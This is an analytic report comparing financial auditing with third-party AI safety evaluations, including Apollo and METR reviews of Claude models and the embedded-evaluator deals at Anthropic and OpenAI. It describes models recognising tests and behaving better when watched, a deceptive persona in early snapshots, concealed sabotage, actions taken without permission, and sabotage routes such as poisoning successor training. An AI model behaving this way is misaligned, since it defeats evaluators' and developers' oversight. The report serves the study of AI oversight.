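The Pentagon failed its ninth straight audit in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). At the time, the administration was asking Congress for a record $1.5 trillion in defence spending. The department runs about 149 financial management systems, some of which use 50-year-old code. Its financial management has been on the High-Risk List of GAO, Congress's audit agency, since 1995.

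In at least the first eight Pentagon audits, the auditors could not tell whether the accounts were wrong. News reports usually say that the Pentagon "failed" its audits, but under the labels used for the customer-service agent, these eight would count as having no usable result.

The disclaimers have done some good. Congress gave the department ten years to pass, ending in the financial year that starts in October 2027, and modernising the old systems has become a priority. The number of clean opinions among its 25 separately audited units rose from 11 to 14 in a year. These are not the piecemeal opinions that auditors must avoid, because each unit has its own accounts and audit.

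The department's progress also depends on the measure used. The 14 units are 56 per cent of the total by number, and The Straits Times reports that they hold 56 per cent of the department's assets and 86 per cent of its liabilities. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026) gives the department's own figures as more than 56 per cent of assets and over 90 per cent of liabilities, but these include opinions that the department had not yet received and expected in January and February 2027.

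The consequences of a disclaimer depend on who receives it. The SEC rejects financial statements that come with one, while Congress continues to fund a department whose auditors disclaim an opinion, because it needs the department. If AI evaluators adopt the auditors' terms, somebody else, such as the retailer or a regulator, will need to decide what follows from a disclaimer.

### Replacing the auditor to get a better opinion

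A listed company that expects a bad opinion can also dismiss its auditor and hire a more lenient one. This practice, called opinion shopping, is hard to detect because managers seldom admit to it and companies change auditors for many other reasons, such as lower fees.

Lennox thought that a test of opinion shopping should compare the opinion a company received with the one it would have received had it made the opposite choice about keeping or dismissing its auditor. Earlier US studies had instead compared new auditors' first opinions with their predecessors' last ones, and concluded that opinion shopping was futile because the new opinions were generally no more favourable. Lennox estimated the opinions companies would have received in two steps, using 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one.

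The first step was a statistical model that predicted unfavourable opinions from the company's previous opinion, its finances, and whether it had changed auditors. About 7 per cent of the opinions were unfavourable, and most of these expressed doubt about whether the company would survive. New auditors were less likely than existing ones to give an unfavourable opinion to a company that had received one the year before, and more likely to give one to a company that had not. Some companies could therefore gain by switching.

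In the second step, Lennox calculated each company's predicted advantage from a switch:

advantage = P(unfavourable opinion if it keeps the auditor) − P(unfavourable opinion if it switches)

Companies with a larger advantage were significantly more likely to dismiss their auditors. Lennox attributed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17 per cent, to opinion shopping. In those cases, switching lowered the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by 18 percentage points on average. In the other dismissals, it raised the chance by nearly 2 points, which helps explain why the earlier studies found no overall improvement.

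The timing fits this explanation. The suspected shoppers dismissed their auditors an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. A company that waits has a better idea of what its current auditor will conclude, and it leaves the new auditor less time to find problems.

Companies' audit committees, the directors who oversee the auditor, also seem to have noticed the shopping. They approved 37 of 98 suspected shopping dismissals (38 per cent), compared with 379 of 586 other dismissals (65 per cent). The lower rate could partly reflect committees that took no part in the decision, though Lennox found no sign that committees met less often when companies were shopping. Independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved of a shopping dismissal.

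The figure of 142 relies on an inferred motive, since it includes every dismissal in which the model predicted better odds with a new auditor, even if the company changed auditors to get lower fees. The result still held when Lennox removed the 163 companies that had given a reason for the dismissal. The sample also has only 24 qualified opinions and disclaimers, so the study is much better evidence about bankruptcy warnings than about missing evidence.

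Later studies that use Lennox's method agree that clients can obtain better opinions, but disagree about whether this does harm. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* found that auditors more often failed to warn about companies that later collapsed when those companies had switched auditors to avoid a warning. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) reached a milder conclusion about US companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2017. These companies did avoid warnings, but mostly when their risk of bankruptcy was low, and they tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms. This suggests that some of them deserved the better opinion.

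AI developers often choose their own evaluators, so research on when opinion shopping succeeds is relevant to them. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* found opinion shopping mainly where audit firms compete hard for clients. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) studied Chinese companies that got their audit firm to assign a different partner, and found that they were more likely to succeed if they were economically important to the firm. A small evaluation company that gets most of its income from one developer would be under similar pressure.

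US rules make opinion shopping harder to hide. A listed company must promptly announce a change of auditor, along with any disagreements and any modified opinions in the previous two years. Lennox still found evidence of opinion shopping under these rules. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to announce when they replaced an evaluator and what they had disagreed about.

### Assurance on subjects other than accounts

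Accountants also check more than accounts, including greenhouse gas statements, sustainability reports and compliance with a law. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers this work. It uses the same grid of qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions. Its definition of "pervasive" is nearly the same, but refers to "aspects" of the subject instead of accounts and items. The practitioner (the person doing the checking) may give a separate conclusion on each aspect.

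The standard has two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, for example that a company has complied with a law. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work and states only whether anything has come to their attention that suggests a material problem. A limited assurance report must warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower. Limited assurance seems better suited to a one-week evaluation of an AI model.

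When materiality can't be measured in money, practitioners may consider whether a result crosses a set threshold, whether an error was intentional, and how serious the consequences of breaking a rule would be. The IAASB gives the example of an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke one. To decide whether it complied with the law as a whole, the practitioner has to consider how important the broken provision is and how it relates to the others. The retailer has to make the same kind of judgement about seven passes out of ten.

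Several of the rules would prevent gaps or expose them early:

- If the client's proposed terms restrict the work so much that the practitioner expects to disclaim a conclusion, the practitioner must turn the engagement down unless the law requires them to accept it. An evaluator who was due to give an overall verdict on the agent could not have signed a contract that ruled out access to its monitoring.
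- The practitioner may not agree to change the terms later without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence gathered before the change. A developer could not make a bad result disappear by narrowing the scope halfway through.
- The practitioner must ask for a written statement that the company has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. A developer that had tested its own monitoring and kept the results to itself could not honestly sign.

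### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

Auditors compare accounts with detailed, agreed accounting rules. Two auditors may disagree about an estimate, but both know what the accounts are supposed to show. AI evaluators have no comparable rules for what makes a customer-service agent safe.

Money also gives auditors a common scale. If an error of $500,000 would matter to investors, three errors of $200,000 in the same direction matter together, even if none does alone. Evaluators can't add up a leaked address, a wrongly issued refund and a missed abuse alert in this way. Even in accounting, size is only part of materiality, and the PCAOB tells auditors to consider qualitative factors as well, such as how significant an item is to the particular business.

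Auditors often have a legal right to see a company's books, whereas an AI evaluator usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. The SEC and lenders also back an auditor's threat to disclaim. An AI developer may be able to release its product without any outside opinion.

Unlike a ledger, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Accounts also mostly describe the past, while a safety verdict is about future use. Under AS 3105, the absence of conclusive evidence about a future event, such as the outcome of a lawsuit, is not in itself a scope limitation, because that evidence cannot exist yet. There is a scope limitation if the evidence exists, or once did, and the auditor could not get it. By analogy, it is not a scope limitation that an evaluator cannot know what new attacks people will invent against the agent next year, since every evaluation shares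 that uncertainty. But the developer could have let the evaluator find out how well the monitoring caught abuse last month, so the lack of that evidence is a scope limitation.

The best reply to these objections is that ISAE 3000 already covers subjects that are not measured in money. This answers the objection about money, since practitioners reach conclusions about legal compliance by judging seriousness and thresholds. ISAE 3000 also partly answers the objection about access, because it requires practitioners to decline work if they do not expect to get the necessary evidence.

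It does much less to answer the objection about criteria. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must establish before accepting an engagement that there are suitable criteria, meaning ones that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Some claims about the agent could be judged against such criteria. An evaluator could check whether no more than 2 per cent of a specified set of 1,000 spoken attacks succeed, or whether the developer follows its own published procedure for handling abuse. But a practitioner asked to conclude that "the agent is safe" would have to refuse the engagement until someone had defined what safe meant for that agent, even with full access to all ten components.

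## Cases in which AI evaluators lacked access or usable evidence

AI evaluators have no standard like ISA 705 for when to qualify or disclaim a verdict, so they decide case by case how to describe the evidence they lack. In 2025 and 2026, Apollo Research and METR had to do this for several of the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Claude Opus 4: a warning about a different version

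Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it. In May 2025, Anthropic released a later version that Apollo had not tested.

By the labels used for the customer-service agent, the snapshot failed and Apollo's test of the released model was "not run". The released model might have passed or failed that test. Further training may have removed whatever worried Apollo, or may only have taught the model to show it less often during tests. Apollo's advice was a good reason to repeat the tests on the released model, but it was not a finding about that model.

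Anthropic itself tested several snapshots as well as the final model. Its *System Card* (2025) reports that different snapshots did best in different domains. The company cautiously counted the scores from every snapshot when it decided which safeguards the model needed. This works well for dangerous skills, because a skill that shows up in one snapshot may be latent in the others. It works less well for a tendency such as deceptiveness, which developers try to train away. An early result can then be out of date, so the released version has to be tested separately.

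Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model could give enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to require them, but it couldn't rule this out. It had ruled this out for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, so it kept the lower level of safeguards for that model.

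In August 2025, about three months after customers began using Opus 4, the outside organisation METR began reviewing Anthropic's case that the model was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen in early snapshots. METR also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" in those snapshots and the effect of the company's countermeasures. Anthropic supplied evidence, which METR did not publish.

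### Claude Opus 4.6: a clean result of little value

In preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant pursuit of goals that the developer never intended. But the model showed signs of evaluation awareness, which limited what Apollo could conclude from the tests.

An auditor asked only about the model's alignment would probably have to disclaim an opinion on evidence like this. A model that recognises some tests may have recognised others without showing it, so the doubt applies to the whole set of tests, which makes the problem pervasive in auditors' terms. An accountant who gives limited assurance has done enough work for finding no problems to count as evidence, so "no egregious misalignment" has less support here, though it may sound similar.

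The developer had let the evaluator run its tests, but the model's own behaviour made the evidence hard to use. Auditors usually deal with other causes. An auditor would ask the developer's board to lift a restriction, but that alone could not solve this problem.

Anthropic had much more evidence than Apollo's tests. Its *System Card* (2026) describes automated audits of the model's behaviour, trial use inside and outside the company, and tests by two outside organisations, UK AISI and Andon Labs. Anthropic concluded that the model was well aligned and that its rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as its predecessor's. The model had become better at concealing sabotage and sometimes acted without permission when operating a computer, but Anthropic did not think these changes affected the decision to deploy it. Anthropic also studied evaluation awareness by suppressing the model's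 internal representations of being tested and observing how it then behaved.

### How evaluation awareness biases a result

Models' awareness of being tested seems to have risen quite quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported test awareness rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models that had undergone more reinforcement learning (training by reward). Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also described experiments in which covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers reduced a model's awareness and fell when they increased it.

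That second result matters more for interpreting a test because it shows the direction of the error. If models behave better when they know they are being tested, the trials this awareness changes are more likely to be ones in which the model would have behaved badly. Statisticians would call the true results of those trials "missing not at random", and an evaluator cannot recover them by reweighting the other trials.

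Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 test scenarios, but its written reasoning shows that it suspected a test in 206 of them. An evaluator who trusted all 1,000 results would use the rule of three to put the upper limit on misbehaviour at 0.3 per cent. Excluding the 206 raises the limit to about 0.4 per cent, but that figure covers only scenarios like the other 794. For the full 1,000, the worst-case bounds are zero and 20.6 per cent. Even these bounds assume that the model wrote down every suspicion it had.

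METR doubted that assumption in its review of Opus 4. It thought the model could easily have learned to recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing, and that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that such awareness had affected its alignment tests. This concerned METR less because Opus 4 had limited capabilities and earlier models had caused few problems.

*Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research institute IAPS, says that outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lack the time and access to test rigorously whether models recognize that they are being evaluated. It also urges governments to help keep models' written reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about models that deliberately underperform comes from reading it. Apollo has argued since May 2026 that evaluators need deeper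 access, including white-box access. This would let them look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, instead of relying on the model to mention it.

### What METR could see in the first sabotage review

METR's work on Opus 4 differed from Apollo's. Anthropic had written a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by undermining safety research. METR planned to assess the report's argument and evidence, mostly without running new tests.

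Anthropic gave METR the full unredacted report, a critique by the company's own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a capability threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic knew of no reason to think the model's written reasoning was misleading. Anthropic completed the list, but METR was unable to publish the answers.

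Some of the information was hard to check:

- METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in order to catch any misrepresentation. By publication it had managed to interview one, who gave no substantially different account.
- Anthropic shared estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR could not verify them directly.
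- METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of recorded model behaviour, but dropped the idea after concluding with Anthropic's researchers that the recordings did not match what the monitors looked for.

The list of assumptions led to one important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but it was wrong or at least too confident. An evaluator who had not asked for details would have relied on it.

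METR judged the redactions in the public version on four points: their scope, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was reasonable, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and METR thought them reasonable. The only ones that affected METR's assessment concerned the computing estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public report describes what kind of information Anthropic had supplied on these points.

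METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its final review listed three significant issues, down from six in an earlier draft, but METR did not think any of them overturned that conclusion. One was the effect of evaluation awareness. Another was that the model might pursue bad goals without ever putting them into words. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning a later model's training data.

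### The second review and its private corrections

METR began its official review of Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, after the model's public release. Anthropic shared the full text of its new sabotage report and answered more than two dozen questions. The public version has five redacted passages, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said it redacted four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR would have added "operational security" as a reason for the public safety redaction, and noted that one of the other four passages was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

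Readers of the public report would have learned more from what Anthropic told METR privately than from the five redacted passages. Anthropic had run an automated scan of its training environments for features that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Anthropic then had people do a basic review of the unscanned environments to check that they looked no more worrying than the rest. Based on this and other information, METR downgraded the matter from a significant issue to a minor one. This kind of follow-up is the right response when a scan fails to run, and Anthropic could have reported both the failure and the review publicly with little difficulty.

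In another case, Anthropic disclosed that a test had failed to bring out what the model could do, and wrote that it had no confidence in the value of the results. The test was meant to measure whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never notice. The model's score was low, which a less careful developer could have presented as reassuring. METR asked Anthropic to state the model's performance as well, and Anthropic added information that resolved the issue.

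In a third private disclosure, Anthropic told METR that experiments on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological faults, and that the model was probably less capable than the published scores implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in the report's other experiments.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, with stronger reservations than before. It expected the model to recognise many artificial test scenarios, and it knew of low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from that assessment. This was the only one of the 15 claims METR rated where it marked its agreement "Uncertain", which is about as close as it came to disclaiming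 an opinion on part of a case.

The doubt about the alignment assessment extended to everything that relied on that assessment. METR said this weakened the arguments about three of the eight ways in which sabotage might occur. It still agreed overall, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody could have offered before the release.

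METR also recommended increasing the monitoring coverage of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 10 per cent to closer to 100 per cent. The low coverage is a gap in a safeguard, and it also weakens statements such as "we have found no serious incidents", because their value as evidence depends on how much use was monitored.

As with the review of automated research that METR published in May, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and METR wrote separate reviews of the original report and a revised draft. The second review dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR recommends that readers use the first, since those who saw only the second would not know that these issues had been dropped.

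### The case for working inside the company

Evaluators did all this work outside the companies' main development process or after a release. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside tests had often come too late because evaluators received only the final version, shortly before the public did. Companies use their models internally for long periods before then, and during that time a misaligned model might start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo cited a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo said the incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

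The argument about timing is persuasive, but it does not by itself require evaluators to work inside the developer, since Apollo had tested an early snapshot of Opus 4 from outside. That test also shows a danger of testing early, because an evaluator who sees only an early version has no findings about the version people use. The stronger reason for working inside is that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which are not part of any snapshot. Apollo stood to gain from the change because it had already taken steps to become an embedded evaluator.

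Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to do so whatever the others did. The outsiders would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately cited commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is a looser promise than employee-like access.

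Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions. Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. Readers could then also see which claim each missing piece of evidence affected.

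### Anthropic's October arrangement

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company prefers to let outsiders see the material and publish reasoned conclusions.

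The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, gives the details. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. Three kinds of information named in the announcement stay closed:

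- Customer data. METR may therefore have to rely on summaries when it wants to know how the public uses or abuses a model.
- Communications protected by legal privilege. If lawyers direct the investigation of an incident, some of the findings could fall under this heading.
- The architecture of the models, meaning their internal design. Anthropic says that leaks are a serious danger here because evaluators also work with its competitors, and that the information seldom matters to risk.

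A model's architecture sometimes matters to an evaluation. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other assumptions, that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next, because such computation could allow hidden reasoning. Anthropic allows staff to share architectural information when it is highly relevant and they have explicit internal approval.

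Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators need for a narrow investigation, and they need its approval to publish. In the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, and the evaluators can say publicly whether they thought the redactions were justified. METR, the only evaluator in the third tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the categories, so the public's main protection against an important omission is METR's right to describe the access and information it had.

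The other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which works on biological security, was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. For a pilot review published in July, SecureBio had received an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material. Anthropic had also answered more than 70 questions over two months, and it had the right to veto the result. Anthropic also engaged the consultancy Accenture and pays it directly, although Anthropic would prefer that a pooled fund or a government paid.

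Before Amodei made the pledge, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The October terms partly address the last objection by giving METR a right to publish without approval. But METR still isn't comparable to the bank examiners Anthropic cites as a precedent, because the law gives those examiners their access. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as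 well as access.

### When the redactions began to matter

On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had commissioned the review under the older terms, which included a veto that it did not use. 春夏冬 reports that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. A favourable result from methods that cannot reliably detect a high risk is weak evidence, even when the conclusion is correct.

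This time the redactions in Anthropic's report hid information that affected METR's assessment. The unredacted version contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded. After reading them, METR thought that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public information suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

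In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, but outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation against the redacted evidence.

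| METR's review | What the public could not see | Effect on METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 | Small technical passages | Only the computing estimates and the differences between models mattered |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Five passages | Little |
| October 2026, misalignment | Examples of bad behaviour and the monitors' responses, among other things | Higher risk on two routes and weaker monitoring than public information implied |
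| November 2026, research speed | Most of the most informative evidence | Large |

Four reviews on different subjects are too few to establish a trend. Still, an evaluator with deeper access will tend to find more information that the company wants to keep secret, so the gap between what the evaluator knows and what the public can check may widen even as the evaluation improves.

### OpenAI's November agreements

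OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, as a first phase. It also published protocols, including ones on settling disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model snapshots, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Anthropic starts from general access with listed exclusions, whereas OpenAI starts from a defined question and gives the access it considers necessary. With OpenAI's approach, an evaluator might not discover that something relevant lay outside the question.

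Apollo Research sent the largest task list. Six people are to spend four months investigating whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would detect it. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the lack of attestation limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

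| Evaluator | What the arrangement opens | What stays closed or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk team can see | Customer data, privileged communications, usually architecture |
| Lowest-tier evaluators at Anthropic | What Anthropic thinks a narrow investigation needs | Everything else, and publication without approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, snapshots, training data and monitoring records | Unselected material, and staff accounts that nobody attests to or confirms |
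| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Other training runs, in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with further access on request | Requests OpenAI declines, and public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of the internals of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

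METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run, and it and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors. Mowshowitz considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work for OpenAI than to independent assessment, since its findings are meant mainly to help the company improve its models.

OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and welcomes the pilots, which nobody forced OpenAI to run. But he points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September, and he argues that the terms fall short of it. Both can be right, because working with outside evaluators is enough to meet the Accord commitments but not Altman's stricter promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Transluce has also said its pilot did not offer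 access comparable to an employee's.

The dispute had intensified by 4 December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. OpenAI says the pilot provides models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI provides these for only a small part of its work. Apollo might then learn a lot about its first question but little about what models do when OpenAI's staff use them.

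Researchers at Nightingale told EconoTimes that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on its other questions, and has promised to list the questions it could not assess in each report.

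## Whether other evidence can stand in for a missing test

Apollo's reports on OpenAI will list the questions it could not assess, but anyone who relies on the verdict will still want answers. Developers and evaluators often try to answer such questions with *substitute evidence*, which is evidence used in place of a test that nobody did. Financial auditors do something similar when they use an alternative procedure.

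For the customer-service agent, the evaluator ran out of time to test persistent memory. The developer might offer results for the memory in last year's version, the agent's good results in text chat, or a letter stating that the memory is safe. All three offers rely on the same argument:

1. An evaluator tested component A and got a good result.
2. Component B resembles A in everything that affects the result.
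3. Component B would therefore give a similar result.

The evaluator can usually check the first premise against A's test records. The second is harder to check, and people often support it only with a shared name. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that the "legal tasks" in a benchmark may have little in common with the "legal tasks" a law firm performs. Reynolds instead compares the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period covered. Text chat and memory differ on almost all of these five.

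| | Text chat test | What a finding on memory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The agent in one conversation | The agent and what it has stored |
| Population | Attacks that begin and end in one conversation | Attacks spread over several conversations |
| Conditions | Empty memory | Memory filled by earlier use |
| Outcome | A harmful answer in the same conversation | A leak, or a planted instruction that takes effect later |
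| Period | The version tested | The version customers will use |

Wherever a row differs, somebody has to show that the difference is harmless, and the results for A can't show that. Reynolds borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman: every emerald examined so far fits both the rule "green" and the rule "green if first examined before a certain date, otherwise blue". Similarly, the text chat results fit both "the agent resists attacks" and "the agent resists attacks that arrive in one conversation". These two descriptions have different implications for memory, and running more attacks in single conversations would not show which is right.

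### Results from an earlier model

Test results from an earlier version of a system may not be an adequate substitute for a missing test, even though developers usually keep much of that version. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, says that a property verified for one version needs reassessment when later versions inherit, combine or transform its changes.

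The European Union's code of practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, has rules for relying on a resemblance between models. Signatories may skip outside evaluation of a model for a particular risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They must meet three conditions:

- They foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from differences too small to matter.
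- They know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

The second condition is the most useful because it requires fresh results from the new model, but it covers only capabilities. The third depends on what the developer knows, so a developer that never looked for a change in the model's tendencies can truthfully say it knows of none. The code, however, requires a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

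The reference model may also not have been through the full assessment. A model that was on the market before the code's safety chapter appeared can serve as a reference without that assessment if the developer knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 directly, and it outscored Mythos Preview on two evaluations related to chemical and biological weapons. An overall ranking therefore isn't enough, and a developer relying on the EU code would have to explain why such increases did not matter.

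### Tests of another product

A result can fail to carry over even between two uses of the same product. Reynolds imagines a law firm that uses an AI application to draft research memos, which lawyers then review. The firm will accept the application for a type of request if it can be confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the reviewed memos contain a substantive defect.

| Type of request | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | 95 per cent bound on the defect rate |
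|---|---|---|---|
| Is this termination clause enforceable? | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% |

Both types of request concern employment law, and the model, database and review procedure are the same. Someone who tested only the first type would probably have approved the second. The example shows that evidence is needed before assuming a test result also holds for a similar task in the same product. Its numbers are invented, so they don't show how often this happens.

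Testing the same memory software in another company's agent would have the same weakness, because that agent might serve customers who never share an account, or might lack a refund tool that an attacker could exploit with a planted instruction.

### A developer's written assurance

A reader who accepts a written assurance has to trust that the developer has good evidence for it, and sometimes the developer has none. Reynolds describes legal-research companies that advertised their AI tools as free of invented answers, in one case promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The companies made this claim because the tools were designed to search trusted databases before answering. In a study published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both gave false or unsupported answers to more than 17 per cent of queries, and the Thomson Reuters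 tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent.

The companies had inferred the behaviour of the whole product from a property of one component, without testing the product itself. A developer could make the same mistake by writing that the agent's memory is safe because the data is encrypted. Encryption protects the data from thieves, but the agent can still read the data and repeat it to the wrong customer.

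Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels, based partly on how much the auditors rely on the company's own statements. Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Only the highest level is meant to rule out deception serious enough to matter. As of January 2026, neither of the top two levels was yet feasible.

An assurance is more useful if the evaluator can check it. If a developer writes "We ran 400 attacks across pairs of accounts on version 2.1, none succeeded, and the logs are attached" instead of "Our memory system is safe", the assurance becomes a test report, and the evaluator can re-run some of the attacks. Asking for detail can also lead the developer to correct a mistaken belief, as METR found when Anthropic revised its first answer about training pressure on Claude Opus 4's reasoning.

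### Four errors that make a substitute look better than it is

Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when someone draws a wrong conclusion by treating one part of a system or company as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

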